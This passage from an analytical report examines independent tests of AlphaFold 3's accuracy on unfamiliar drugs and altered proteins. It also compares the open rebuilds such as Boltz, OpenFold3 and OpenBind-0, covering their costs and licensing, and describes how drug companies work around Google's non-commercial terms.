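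They also measured how closely each test complex resembled the training data by looking for the training structure with the most similar ligand, in a similar position, in a similar protein pocket. This is stricter than checking dates, because laboratories often publish many structures of the same protein with slightly different drugs. The set includes 171 structures of one coronavirus protein.

All four models did much better on familiar cases than on unfamiliar ones, with AlphaFold 3 slightly ahead of the others. The models usually found the pocket. AlphaFold 3 got the pocket's shape about right in 92% of cases, and most of its errors were in placing the ligand inside it.

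Škrinjar and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which copied the ligand's position from the most similar training structure and adjusted it slightly. On familiar cases, the method came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy, at least by the usual 2 Å standard. They found that 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters were fairly similar to the training data, which helps explain why models score so well on it. The paper's high score can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how the model will do on a new type of drug.

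AlphaFold 3 was also poor at ranking its own structures. The structure it ranked first was often not the best it had produced, and was usually not much better than one picked at random. This fits Pazienza's finding that the top candidates have nearly equal scores.

In a public review of the preprint *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025), readers pointed out that the benchmark may include some of the structures from late 2021 to January 2023 that Google DeepMind had used to choose which version of AlphaFold 3 to keep. This overlap could have helped AlphaFold 3 a little, but it wouldn't explain why the model did badly on unfamiliar cases.

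#### Altered binding sites

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025), Masters, Mahmoud and Lill changed proteins so that a ligand should no longer bind, and checked whether the co-folding models' predictions changed accordingly.

They started with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. AlphaFold 3 placed ATP within 0.2 Å of its true position. Masters and colleagues then altered all 11 amino acids that touched it, in three ways:

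- They replaced them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the attraction.
- They replaced them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket.
- They replaced each with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

AlphaFold 3 and the three other models that Masters and colleagues tested still tended to put ATP in or near the old pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping. They repeated the three changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3 alone. After each change, the model kept the ligand in the same position in more than half of the cases it had originally got right. Its confidence was a poor warning of these errors. Among the complexes it was most confident about, the ligand was in the correct original position in 78% before the changes and in 42% to 52% after them.

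The glycine test is the weakest of the three. In physics simulations by Masters and colleagues, ATP still spent 42% of the time in the glycine pocket, compared with 61% in the natural one, so a model that leaves ATP there isn't making an obvious mistake. ATP never stayed bound in simulations of the other two versions, so failures on those tests are much more convincing.

AlphaFold 3 did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added more and more methyl groups to a sugar so that it would no longer fit its pocket, the model gradually moved the sugar out of the pocket. In the simulations, the sugar had almost stopped binding after two additions.

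These proteins are deliberately unnatural, and part of the failure comes from the input. AlphaFold 3's search for related sequences probably finds the same relatives for a protein with 11 altered amino acids as for the original. The results are a good reason not to use the model to predict whether a mutation stops a drug from binding, but they are weaker evidence about its accuracy on ordinary proteins.

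#### More favourable results

AlphaFold 3 looked better in a large test on Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports that the model placed 94% of the ligands it could score in the right area of the pocket. A conventional docking program placed 83% there, even though it started from an experimental structure of the protein. Co-folding models also predicted the positions of ligands unlike those in their training data.

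This result is compatible with the one from Basel. Laboratories had already published structures of Mac1 with other inhibitors, so the pocket was known even though the ligands were new. Many drug projects are in the same position. Reaching the right area is also easier than getting within 2 Å.

A blind contest on antiviral drugs also gave mixed results. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* reports that several entries using co-folding models succeeded in more than 80% of cases and ranked at the top. A simple method that copied the positions of known ligands later reached about 70%. AlphaFold 3 therefore seems useful for new drugs in well-studied pockets and much less reliable for new ways of binding, which chemists could not have learned from Google DeepMind's own paper.

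#### Which tests needed the weights

Most of these tests would have been impossible on the 2024 server, but not all of them:

| Test | Did it need local weights? |
| --- | --- |
| Proteins that switch shape (Chakravarty and colleagues) | Not necessarily, because proteins alone fit the server's input |
| 2,600 complexes (Škrinjar and colleagues) | Yes. Many ligands were not on the server's list, and five seeds each would take over a year at 30 one-seed jobs a day |
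| ATP in an altered CDK2 (Masters and colleagues) | Probably not, because ATP is a common biological molecule and users can enter any protein sequence |
| Altered ligands (Masters and colleagues) | Yes. The server did not accept unusual molecules |
| 557 Mac1 complexes | Yes. The ligands were new drug-like molecules |
| Different chips and precision (Pazienza) | Yes. He had to choose the hardware and edit the code |

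### Training code and data

Tests on a finished model can show that it fails on unfamiliar drugs, but they can't easily show why. The model may have trained on too few examples, or its design may prevent it from learning the physics. Škrinjar and colleagues suspect both. They note that Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more structures than Boltz-1 but is not noticeably better at unfamiliar cases. *Boltz-1 as a force field*, a 2026 conference paper, looks for causes in the design and the training objective, using the openly licensed Boltz-1 as its example. The most direct way to separate the explanations is to train the same model several times on different data.

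#### What OpenFold learned about AlphaFold 2

AlQuraishi's group developed OpenFold, a trainable version of AlphaFold 2. They recreated the training data and trained the model from scratch. On nearly 200 test proteins, OpenFold was about as accurate as the original, so other scientists could be confident that the published method produced AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

The full training run took about 50,000 hours of graphics-processor time, but OpenFold reached 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of that. This made it practical for the group to do many short runs with reduced data. They scored the results with lDDT, a measure of local accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

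OpenFold's developers first removed proteins from the training data at random. Trained on 10,000 protein chains, less than 8% of the full set, OpenFold scored over 0.81, compared with a peak of 0.83 on the full set. With only 1,000 chains it scored 0.64, slightly above the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 in the 2018 CASP contest.

Then they removed whole families of shapes, which lowered the score more. It fell from 0.81 with all known protein topologies (ways a chain can fold) to 0.57 with only 5% of them. A model trained on proteins made mainly of helices still scored 0.69 on a general test set. AlQuraishi described this experiment to GEN as training on helices alone, although the training set also contained a small proportion of sheets.

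Ahdritz and colleagues concluded that the model learns from local patterns and can apply them to unfamiliar folds. This result is far more encouraging than the one for AlphaFold 3 and drugs. One likely reason is that AlphaFold 2 uses an alignment of related protein sequences, which contains many clues about a protein's shape, even when the model has never seen the fold. A new drug molecule has no such alignment, so the finding may not carry over to ligands.

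During the retraining, some runs that used DeepMind's original recipe got stuck at low accuracy for a long time. Of five runs that the group compared, two converged late and one never did. Without DeepMind's training code, the group couldn't tell whether the fault lay in DeepMind's method or in their own code. After they changed how the recipe limited large errors, all 15 of their runs converged quickly.

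OpenFold depended partly on AlphaFold 2. Its training data included structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted for about 270,000 alignments, as in DeepMind's own method. The OpenFold team left these structures out of the reduced-data experiments so that information from the full training set could not leak in.

#### What OpenFold3 makes possible

Google's terms forbid anyone to use AlphaFold 3's predictions to train a similar model. According to the OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report*, the developers instead used AlphaFold 2's weights, which have permissive terms, to predict structures for 13 million protein sequences. They made the RNA structures with an earlier version of OpenFold3.

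OpenFold has published the result in full. A March 2026 announcement on Business Wire lists the training data, weights, training and inference code, and evaluation scripts, all under permissive licences. The download includes the set of 13 million sequences.

Scientists with enough computing power could now repeat the reduced-data experiments for drugs. For example, they could remove every structure of a family such as the kinases, retrain the model and test how well it places kinase drugs. If it did much worse, they could put some of the structures back to find out how many it needs. They could also add a drug company's private structures, a use that AlQuraishi mentioned to GEN when his group began the rebuild.

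Outsiders can't use OpenFold3 to determine exactly how AlphaFold 3 would behave. OpenFold3's second preview still trails AlphaFold 3 in some areas, such as antibody predictions that use many seeds, and nobody outside Google can be sure why.

Outsiders can look for errors because the code and data are public. The developers have already found several of their own mistakes. The first preview had three bugs, including one in which the program multiplied the identification numbers of protein chains instead of checking whether they matched. While preparing the second preview, the developers used a mathematical library for AMD chips that made some of the RNA training structures chemically less plausible.

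### Who can do these checks

AlphaFold 3's current terms allow approved scientists at non-commercial organisations to run the released model and test it on cases they choose. These scientists can do most of what the open letter to *Nature* asked for in May 2024, except exactly reproduce results from unreleased versions.

They can also publish enough for others to repeat their work. Pazienza released his inputs under CC BY 4.0, his code under the MIT licence and his AlphaFold 3 predictions under Google's non-commercial output terms. Masters and colleagues shared their predictions in *Co-Folding Model Predictions* (2025) under each model's own terms. Another university can repeat either study once Google approves its application for the weights.

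Nobody outside Google can retrain AlphaFold 3, but academics and companies may build and train a similar model, as the OpenFold3 team did.

Company scientists may not run AlphaFold 3 to check a published claim, or pay a university to do it for them. The OpenFold3 team, which includes staff from Novo Nordisk, Pfizer and Nvidia, obtained AlphaFold 3 results through an academic collaborator to compare with those of its own model. The team's report gives no reason for this, but Google's terms are a plausible one.

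This is a loss for academics too, because drug companies have some of the best test data for the model. They hold many unpublished structures of proteins with drugs bound to them, which can't have been in AlphaFold 3's public training data. They can give some of these to a contest, as they did for CASP in 2024, but Google's terms stop them from running the model on the rest themselves.

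## Whether open rebuilds make up for the restrictions

Company scientists who are not allowed to run AlphaFold 3 can run one of several models that other groups built from its published method. How much the restrictions harm everyone else therefore depends on how soon these open rebuilds arrived, how well they work and how many resources it took to build them.

### Six months to Boltz-1, 22 to a retrainable model

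Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted an equivalent of AlphaFold 3 that people outside academia could use, according to Ouyang's *Democratizing science with Boltz-1*. They released Boltz-1 in November 2024, about six months after the AlphaFold 3 paper and the same month academics got AlphaFold 3's weights. Chai-1 had come out in September, but at first companies could use it only on Chai's server. A company that wanted to run such a model on its own computers therefore waited about six months.

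According to MIT News, AlphaFold 3's restrictions started a global race to build a version for commercial use. The table lists the main results, with delays counted from the paper's publication on 8 May 2024.

| Model | Released | Months after the paper | Licence and parts | Accuracy against AlphaFold 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boltz-1 (MIT) | November 2024 | 6 | MIT licence. Code, weights | Slightly behind on ligands, further behind on antibodies |
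| Protenix (ByteDance) | 2024, version 1 by March 2026 | Under 8 for the first version | Apache 2.0. Code, weights | Version 1 is close on most types of molecule, behind on antibodies |
| Boltz-2 (MIT and Recursion) | June 2025 | 13 | MIT licence. Weights, inference and training code | No better than OpenFold3 overall, but also predicts binding strength |
| RosettaFold-3 (University of Washington and others) | 2025 | Under 20 | BSD, a permissive licence. Code, weights, curated training data | Behind, but closer than earlier rebuilds, according to its developers |
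| OpenFold3 (OpenFold Consortium) | Preview October 2025, training data March 2026 | Nearly 18, then 22 | Apache 2.0, with data under CC BY 4.0. All parts | Close on most types of molecule, behind on ligands and antibodies |
| OpenDDE (Aureka) | July 2026 | 26 | Open source, according to its developer | Too new for the comparison below |
| OpenBind-0 (OpenBind) | August 2026 | 27 | Apache 2.0. Code, weights, data, training recipes | About equal on ligands |

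Unlike AlphaFold 3, which shows only how a drug fits into a protein, Boltz-2 also estimates how strongly the drug binds, as MIT CSAIL's *MIT releases breakthrough protein-binding affinity model* explains. Chemists usually estimate binding strength with slow physical simulations. Passaro, Corso and colleagues report that Boltz-2 approaches the accuracy of these simulations with at least 1,000 times less computing. They developed it with Recursion, a drug-discovery company, only seven months after Boltz-1.

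Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and a drug's mirror image may not bind at all. In *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3*, Corley, Mathis and colleagues gave RosettaFold-3 a better way of handling this difference. They also published AtomWorks, the software they used to prepare the data and train the model.

OpenFold3 took the longest of the true rebuilds. The OpenFold Consortium, a non-profit group of academics and companies, released a preview on 28 October 2025 and added the training data in March 2026. Outsiders therefore waited 22 months after AlphaFold 3's publication for everything they needed to retrain a model close to it. The OpenFold3 Team calls its second preview the only model that meets this description. RosettaFold-3 also came with training data, so the claim depends on how close to AlphaFold 3 a model must be.

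The same group had rebuilt AlphaFold 2 in about half the time, releasing the original OpenFold on 22 June 2022, roughly 11 months after DeepMind put AlphaFold 2 online. Google's restrictions explain only part of the difference. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who leads the project, told Understanding AI (*An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*) that AlphaFold 3 was harder to copy because improving predictions for one kind of molecule often makes them worse for another. He said the first OpenFold largely worked after one training run, while OpenFold3 needed more "nursing".

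The new model also needed about 100 times as much generated data. Woody Sherman, who chairs the consortium's executive committee, told Science News that AlphaFold 3's creators used technical settings that appear in neither the code nor the paper's supplement.

OpenDDE differs from the other entries in the table. Aureka (2026), a company that develops antibodies and other protein drugs, released it on 6 July as an "open-source drug discovery engine". The name is fairly obviously a response to Isomorphic's IsoDDE.

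### How close the rebuilds are

The OpenFold3 Team compared its second preview with AlphaFold 3 and four other open models, and published the results, including some unfavourable to its own model.

AlphaFold 3 was still the best model overall on Runs N' Poses, the protein-ligand benchmark. OpenFold3 did about as well as Protenix at most levels of difficulty. Much of the gap between OpenFold3 and AlphaFold 3 came from OpenFold3's poor ranking of its own candidate structures. The gap was smaller when the team compared the best structure each model produced than when it compared the one each model ranked first. The rebuilders seem to have reproduced the part that generates structures more successfully than the part that ranks them.

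On the FoldBench benchmark, OpenFold3 matched or beat AlphaFold 3 on single proteins and on proteins bound to RNA. It was slightly behind on DNA and RNA by themselves, and on proteins bound to DNA or to other proteins. Most of these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The open rebuilds failed most clearly on antibodies. All the models improve with more attempts, or seeds, but AlphaFold 3 improves faster. The team gave OpenFold3 and Protenix 1,000 seeds each, and both narrowed the gap without closing it. The team stopped testing Boltz-1 at 600 seeds and Chai-1 at 300 because neither looked likely to catch up.

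The team concluded that no reproduction had fully matched AlphaFold 3 on every type of molecule. SandboxAQ, which helped build OpenFold3, advertises the model as "matching the performance" of AlphaFold 3. The team's report is more believable, since the team had every reason to announce a tie if it had achieved one. OpenFold still lists full parity as a goal for the final version.

Companies can also catch up by using an open model that isn't a rebuild. ESMFold2 is one such model, and if independent tests confirm Biohub's reported results, it beats AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, where the rebuilds are weakest.

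### OpenBind-0 and 717 new structures

OpenBind is a British project that measures how small molecules bind to proteins and publishes the results for anyone to use. It built its model, OpenBind-0, on OpenFold3 and trained it on public structures up to June 2025, almost four years after AlphaFold 3's main cut-off. It announced the release on 21 August 2026, according to Tamarind Bio's *Use OpenBind Online*.

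Colbert (2026) reports in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* that OpenBind-0 was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3 and a recent version of Protenix on complexes too new to be in its training data. The developers also used chemical steering, which nudges atoms towards physically possible arrangements as the model positions them. This raised the share of predictions that were both accurate and physically plausible from 48% to 61%. Boltz and Protenix had used similar methods, so OpenBind-0 combines ideas from three open projects.

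OpenBind published 717 new structures with the model. Of these, 547 show fragments, very small molecules that chemists often use to start a drug project, and 170 show hits, which are more promising starting points. The proteins in the structures are FatA, a plant enzyme, and RdRp, which the dengue and Zika viruses use to copy their genetic material.

OpenBind-0 did much better on some proteins than on others. The figures below count a complex as a success if at least one of 25 candidates was right. They include a protein from the enterovirus EV-A71, for which OpenBind had released data earlier.

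| Protein | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| EV-A71 2A protease | 92.2% |
| FatA | 28.2% |
| RdRp from dengue virus | 7.7% |
| RdRp from Zika virus | 6.7% |

On FatA, OpenBind-0 did about twice as well as OpenFold3's second preview (14.5%) but worse than Protenix (39.4%). On RdRp, the co-folding models often predicted the wrong binding site or the wrong pocket shape. RdRp is flexible and unlike most of the training data. Further training on fragment structures from it barely helped.

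These differences between proteins are far larger than the remaining gap between AlphaFold 3 and its rebuilds. A chemist working on dengue would gain little from a perfect copy of AlphaFold 3, because the whole family of models does badly on dengue. Such a chemist needs more data. In Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone*, AlQuraishi says that nothing like the Protein Data Bank exists yet for proteins bound to drugs, and that OpenBind aims to create one.

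Developers of closed models can also use the new data. In June 2026 the drug-discovery company Genesis announced in *Zero-shot Pearl System Surpasses All Cofolding Models on OpenBind* that its Pearl system had beaten AlphaFold 3 and five open models on an earlier OpenBind dataset. Isomorphic Labs is one of OpenBind's industry partners, according to pharmaphorum's *OpenBind unveils its first AI model for drug discovery*.

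### 13 million structures or 40 million

Published accounts differ on how many synthetic structures, those predicted by another model rather than measured in a laboratory, were used to train OpenFold3. When the OpenFold Consortium released the preview, it reported over 13 million, alongside more than 300,000 experimental structures. SandboxAQ gives 40 million for the same model.

The larger number seems to come from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US government laboratory that ran many of the predictions on the El Capitan supercomputer. LLNL's *Record-Breaking Protein-Folding Workflow* (2025) puts the total at more than 41 million proteins. An LLNL presentation from August 2025, two months before the preview, also lists about 41 million predictions among OpenFold3's datasets.

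The OpenFold3 Team's description of its method explains most of the difference. The team started with about 15 million sequences and discarded 2 million that had too few known relatives for a reliable prediction. It then predicted two structures for each of the remaining 13 million and kept the one in which the model was more confident, so it made 26 million predictions to produce 13 million training examples. The other 15 million predictions may have come from earlier runs or from sequences that the team later dropped.

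The better figure for the model's training data is 13 million, which is also the size of the set anyone can download. About 41 million is the number of predictions the laboratory's computers made in the process.

### What the rebuild cost

Mallory Tollefson, OpenFold3's business development manager, told Understanding AI that the project had used about $17 million worth of computing by December 2025. AlQuraishi estimated that the dataset alone had cost around $15 million, or a little over a dollar for each structure in the final set. If both estimates are right, everything else, including training, cost about $2 million. Neither estimate includes salaries.

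Donors supplied this computing, so $17 million is an estimate of its value, not an amount anyone paid. Some of it might have had little other use, because the laboratory made its predictions while it was still testing El Capitan, before the machine moved to national security work. According to LLNL, the job was also a good stress test and helped engineers find hardware bottlenecks. The next open project can't count on access to the world's fastest computer during its testing period.

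The ban on training similar models with AlphaFold 3's predictions hindered the OpenFold3 team less than one might expect. The team generated synthetic data with AlphaFold 2's weights instead, much as Google DeepMind had done for most of AlphaFold 3's own synthetic data. If AlphaFold 2 had carried the terms DeepMind later chose for AlphaFold 3, the team would have had to find or build another model for this step.

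Lifting the ban on distillation wouldn't have saved much of the $15 million either. The team would still have needed to search the databases for related sequences and run a model on millions of proteins. It could have avoided most of that work only if Google DeepMind had published its training set, as the company later did for AlphaGenome. The expense is therefore better evidence of the cost of withholding data than of banning distillation.

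The ban on training with AlphaFold 3's outputs did affect OpenFold3's smaller datasets. AlphaFold 2 can't predict RNA structures, so the team had to train a first version of OpenFold3 to generate them for the second. The team kept about 125,000 of these structures. AlphaFold 3 could have supplied them from the start, probably with fewer errors for the new model to learn.

The larger loss may be in accuracy. OpenFold3 is weakest at ranking its own candidate structures and at predicting antibodies, and AlphaFold 3 is better at both. A developer who could train on AlphaFold 3's predictions and confidence scores might well close some of that gap. But Google's terms forbid such training, so any estimate of the improvement is a guess.

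LLNL cites restrictions on distillation as a reason for working on open models. It wants to adapt structure predictors for biodefence and needs the right to train new models on their predictions. The ban on distillation therefore made the rebuilders' technical work harder but also helped them gain LLNL's support.

### A healthier field or repeated work

An optimist could argue that Google helped science by restricting AlphaFold 3. Scientists now have several independent models of similar accuracy, when they might otherwise have had one. They also have training code and data that Google has never released, and a model that predicts binding strength. Boltz's models alone have had more than 5 million downloads, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026).

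The response to AlphaFold 2's release gives this argument some support. DeepMind released the model's weights to everyone but withheld the alignments it had computed for training. Most groups then adjusted the existing model instead of training their own, because the alignments took a lot of computation to recreate. If Google had released AlphaFold 3 in the same way, there would probably have been fewer rebuilds. Independent rebuilds are also scientifically useful because they test whether the published method works and can expose mistakes in its description, such as the errors Ligo reported in the pseudocode.

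The same history also counts against the optimistic view that open rebuilds make up for the restrictions. OpenFold already existed, and drug companies had been helping to pay for it since June 2022, almost two years before AlphaFold 3. One of its original aims was to give those companies a model they could legally use. Once DeepMind loosened AlphaFold 2's licence, that aim became irrelevant and the group could concentrate on its other work. A permissive licence for AlphaFold 3 would again have spared the group from having to build a model that companies could legally use.

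On a pessimistic reading, talented people spent one or two years repeating finished work. At least five groups trained models on largely the same public structures and reached roughly the same accuracy. LabCritics' *BoltzMol-1, BoltzProt-1 and the Boltz API* (2026) describes structure prediction as close to a commodity. The open groups had only just made AlphaFold 3 reproducible when the leading closed model, Isomorphic's IsoDDE, surpassed it. Isomorphic announced IsoDDE in February 2026, a month before the OpenFold Consortium published its training data.

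AlQuraishi's comments on IsoDDE suggest that open rebuilds are far behind it. He told Scientific American that he was most impressed by its predictions for molecules very different from its training data. "That's the really hard problem," he said, and he thought Isomorphic must have done "something pretty novel". AlphaFold 3 and its rebuilds do worst on such molecules, so a better copy of AlphaFold 3 wouldn't help much.

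Gabriele Corso, who led the development of Boltz-1 and Boltz-2, was more optimistic in the same Scientific American article, because he thought public data still left plenty of room for improvement. He may be right, but other scientists will benefit only if developers publish the improvements, and his company launched its first closed models four months after the article.

The pessimist is mostly right about Boltz-1 and the first version of Protenix, because their developers had to spend months recreating a model that already existed. Google could have spared them that work with a different licence. The MIT group behind Boltz-1 quickly went on to predict binding strength, which suggests it might have used those months for new research.

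Most of the cost of OpenFold3 shouldn't be attributed to the restrictions on AlphaFold 3. DeepMind never published the training code for AlphaFold 2 either, so even if it had released AlphaFold 3's weights under a permissive licence, scientists would probably still have wanted a version they could retrain. OpenFold3 gave outsiders that version for the first time, and OpenBind has already built on it.

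Whether open rebuilds make up for the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 depends on the user's task. A company that wants to see how a small molecule fits into a well-studied protein has had a reasonable substitute since late 2024. A company that designs antibodies still had no rebuild that matched AlphaFold 3 almost two years after the paper. A scientist who wants to check what Google DeepMind reported about AlphaFold 3 itself needs the original model.

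### Who pays for open models

AlQuraishi asked drug companies for money and computing. They guard their own data closely, but they didn't want to depend on Google. In return, OpenFold's members get early access to its models and a vote on research priorities. Understanding AI divides the $17 million by 37 to get about $460,000 per member, and argues that this is cheaper than licensing a model from a supplier such as Isomorphic. However, the members' actual shares were unequal, and Isomorphic doesn't sell such licences. Its president, Max Jaderberg, said in November 2026 that "we're not selling access to the models".

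OpenFold3 is free for everyone, so a company can contribute nothing and get the same model a little later. Members therefore need some other reason to pay. One is influence over the research. Some members are also using OpenFold3 to build an improved version for themselves. Five drug companies have agreed to train this shared version on their private structures without showing them to each other, and only companies that supply data will be able to use it.

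Even so, the OpenFold Consortium isn't financially secure. When it released the training data, it said that models of this size need continuing investment and invited new partners to help.

Governments and philanthropists pay for some of the others. OpenBind has an £8 million grant from the British government, according to the University of Oxford, and trained its first model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer. Biohub relies on its founders' fortune. These funders don't need income from a model, though they can change their priorities. ByteDance can afford to give Protenix away for as long as it wants, but has made no comparable public commitment to fund a successor.

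AlQuraishi also considered the usual alternative, a start-up. He told Understanding AI that he stayed in academia partly to work on basic questions with no quick return, such as simulating an entire cell. That might take decades, and investors rarely wait that long.

#### Boltz's newest models

Boltz's founders chose to raise money from investors and turned the MIT project into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. In January 2026 the company announced $28 million in funding and a partnership with Pfizer, according to TechRepublic's *Boltz Bags $28M Funding and Pfizer Partnership for Biomolecular AI Boost*.

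Boltz's early record on openness was excellent. Boltz-1, Boltz-2 and BoltzGen, a model from late 2025 that designs new proteins, all have the MIT licence. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen* includes a section headed "Our Commitment to Open Science". Understanding AI reported that the company intended to keep its models open and earn money from services, such as adapting them to a customer's data, but warned that its incentives favoured making them less open.

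Boltz's newest models are not open. On 16 June 2026 the company launched BoltzMol-1, which searches for small molecules that might become drugs, and BoltzProt-1, which designs proteins. Customers use both through a paid API or partner platforms. In the abstract for a talk that month, Corso listed Boltz-1, Boltz-2 and BoltzGen as open source and mentioned separate "proprietary work".

The difference in quality looks substantial. By Boltz's account, BoltzProt-1 nearly tripled BoltzGen's success rate at designing nanobodies for ten difficult targets. BoltzMol-1 found confirmed hits for six of ten targets, with only 28 to 51 compounds tested per target. BoltzMol-1 is built around a version of Boltz-2 that the company adapted for this purpose. The MIT licence allows any other company to adapt Boltz-2 and keep the result private too.

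Investors approved of the change. Tech.eu's *London-based Boltz raises $110M Series A* (2026) reports that Boltz raised another $110 million in November 2026, less than a year after its public launch. Isomorphic had raised $5 billion two days earlier. Boltz says paid use rose 50-fold between June and November, but it has not disclosed the starting level or its revenue.

Cheap access makes the restrictions less of a burden for users. Buntz (2026), in *Boltz built its drug-discovery API ‘for agents as much as for people’*, reports that prices start at 2.5 cents per prediction and that, according to Corso, using Boltz's API costs no more than running the models oneself. At that starting price, one company's notional $460,000 share of OpenFold3 would buy about 18 million predictions. This could make it harder for OpenFold to recruit sponsors, at least among companies that only want predictions.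 Companies that want to retrain a model on their own structures still need the weights and the training code.

The open Boltz models remain free to use, copy and improve, whatever the company does next. But BoltzGen, the newest, was a year old by the November funding round, and Boltz had not announced an open successor.

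## What non-commercial terms mean for companies

Companies can pay to use Boltz's closed models. Google does not sell access to AlphaFold 3, so companies have no legitimate way to run it.

### Who the terms exclude

Non-commercial terms most obviously hurt large drug companies, but these companies are also the best able to cope because they have their own protein structures, software engineers and money for computing. A small biotech might have a dozen chemists and one protein target. It needs a model that works well without further training, and it had none it could run on its own computers until Boltz-1 came out in November 2024.

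Contract research firms do experiments and modelling for other companies, so Google's terms usually exclude both the firm and its client. The terms are less clear when the client is a university. Google DeepMind offers the weights for non-commercial use "by, or on behalf of non-commercial organizations", which seems to cover a contractor working for a university. But it then permits use by researchers affiliated with a non-commercial organisation provided they are not a commercial organisation themselves, so a cautious contractor would not use the weights.

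Non-commercial terms also restrict academics who have a company sponsor or partner. Even when the academics have the weights, these are of little use in a joint project because the company can't use the predictions. The partners will usually find it simpler to choose a model that both may run. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* create the same problem for geneticists who work with companies.

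### What university computing centres tell their users

Companies rarely disclose the time and legal fees a licence requires, but the instructions that university computing centres publish for their users give some idea of the burden.

Most of the centres leave individual researchers to get the weights themselves. The Ohio Supercomputer Center and Arizona State University used to keep central copies but stopped because of the terms. At the University of Manchester, researchers have to tell the support team that they accept the terms and then get their own copy from Google. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, near Munich, guides its users through each field of Google's form.

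The University of Münster and the University of Hong Kong tell each user to request, download and use a personal copy, in almost the same words as Boston University. The universities probably borrowed the text from one another, so one cautious reading of the terms may have spread among them without much legal scrutiny.

HMS Research Computing's *Using AlphaFold 3 on O2* says that Harvard Medical School has permission to keep the model's weights on its own cluster. Its researchers fill in a form to confirm that they accept Google's terms, and staff then give them access. Oregon State University asks users to forward Google's approval email to a member of staff.

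The burden is heaviest for projects that might count as commercial, for which Monash University recommends legal advice on top of the usual paperwork. Researchers in that position could instead download Boltz-2 the same day, and many presumably do.

### Open models, private data and hosted access

A company's simplest option is to use a permissively licensed model. The MIT Jameel Clinic says in *Boltz-2 Released to Democratize AI Molecular Modeling for Drug Discovery* that commercial developers may run Boltz-2 internally and apply their own data. Companies may also build products on these models. According to Business Wire, SandboxAQ used earlier OpenFold work for AQAffinity, which predicts how strongly molecules bind.

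A company can also tune an open model by continuing its training on the company's own structures. Apheris, a Berlin company that sells software for this, tuned OpenFold3 on ten structures of one human enzyme, phosphodiesterase 10. The model had placed the ligand badly before tuning but placed it correctly afterwards. Apheris also reports improvement on 17 other structures that it had kept out of the training. The tuning took 20 hours on one graphics processor and cost less than $100.

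Almost any biotech could afford that, but a vendor naturally chooses a successful example. When OpenBind's developers trained their model further on fragment structures of RdRp, the viral enzyme, the extra training barely helped. A company can't know in advance whether it will help with its own target.

BioPharma Dive's *Why today’s leading drug developers are fine-tuning open models* (2026) presents fine-tuning as a way for companies to keep control of their data and the resulting weights. The argument is reasonable, but the article is an advertisement sponsored by Nebius, which rents out computing power and earns more if drug companies train models.

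Companies that lack the staff or hardware to run an open model can pay someone else to run it. Boltz has its own API, and OpenFold3 is available through Tamarind Bio's website or as a packaged version from NVIDIA. The drug-discovery agent in *El Agente Fármaco* (2026) gets both Boltz-2 and OpenFold3 from NVIDIA, which hosts them among many other tools. Companies couldn't use such an agent if it included AlphaFold 3, so even academic developers have a good reason to choose open models.

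Other companies sign partnerships with AI developers. AstraZeneca has a $1.5 billion partnership with insitro (pharmaphorum, *AI in drug discovery & development*, 2026), and AbbVie signed a multi-year alliance with Iambic in September 2026 (pharmaphorum, *Iambic files IPO after signing up AbbVie as new partner*, 2026). These deals are poor evidence about the effect of Google's terms. AbbVie and AstraZeneca also train their own models with other drug companies, so they evidently want more from a partner than a way to avoid AlphaFold 3's licence.

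### Joint training without sharing data

The most ambitious alternative is the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, in which competing drug companies train a model together. There is little public data in the area they care about most. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, only about 10,600 of the more than 240,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank contain an approved or investigational drug. Drug companies have many more such structures in their own archives.

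Apheris runs the network and supplies the method, federated learning. Each company trains a copy of the model on its own structures, inside its own computer systems, and sends out only the changes to the weights. Apheris' software combines all the companies' changes into one model.

Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025) lists the five companies in the first project as AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda. They started from OpenFold3's second preview and used 20,167 private structures, which roughly tripled the training data containing drugs. The joint training took less than ten weeks.

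The companies kept back 1,056 other private structures for testing. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives the results before and after. The middle row of the table is an estimate calculated from the lead Apheris reports over the best public model.

| Model | High-quality predictions of the interface between protein and ligand | Correct ligand positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenFold3, second preview | 35.6% | 28.9% |
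| Best public model tested | About 41% | About 37% |
| Jointly trained model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

If these figures are right, the jointly trained model placed the ligand correctly in about 190 more test structures than OpenFold3 did, but it still got more than half of the structures wrong. Part of the 18-percentage-point gain came from starting with a fairly weak model. A company could have gained about 8 of those points by switching to the best public model.

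All the figures come from Apheris, which is recruiting members. It claims a lead of 11 points over public models on both measures, but further down the same page it gives 10 points for one of them. The test also favours the new model, because the test structures came from the same five companies as the training data. A company working on quite different proteins might gain less.

AlphaFold 3 is probably not among the "public" models in this comparison, because Google's terms forbid drug companies from running it on their own structures. So it remains unclear whether the companies' combined data let them outperform AlphaFold 3.

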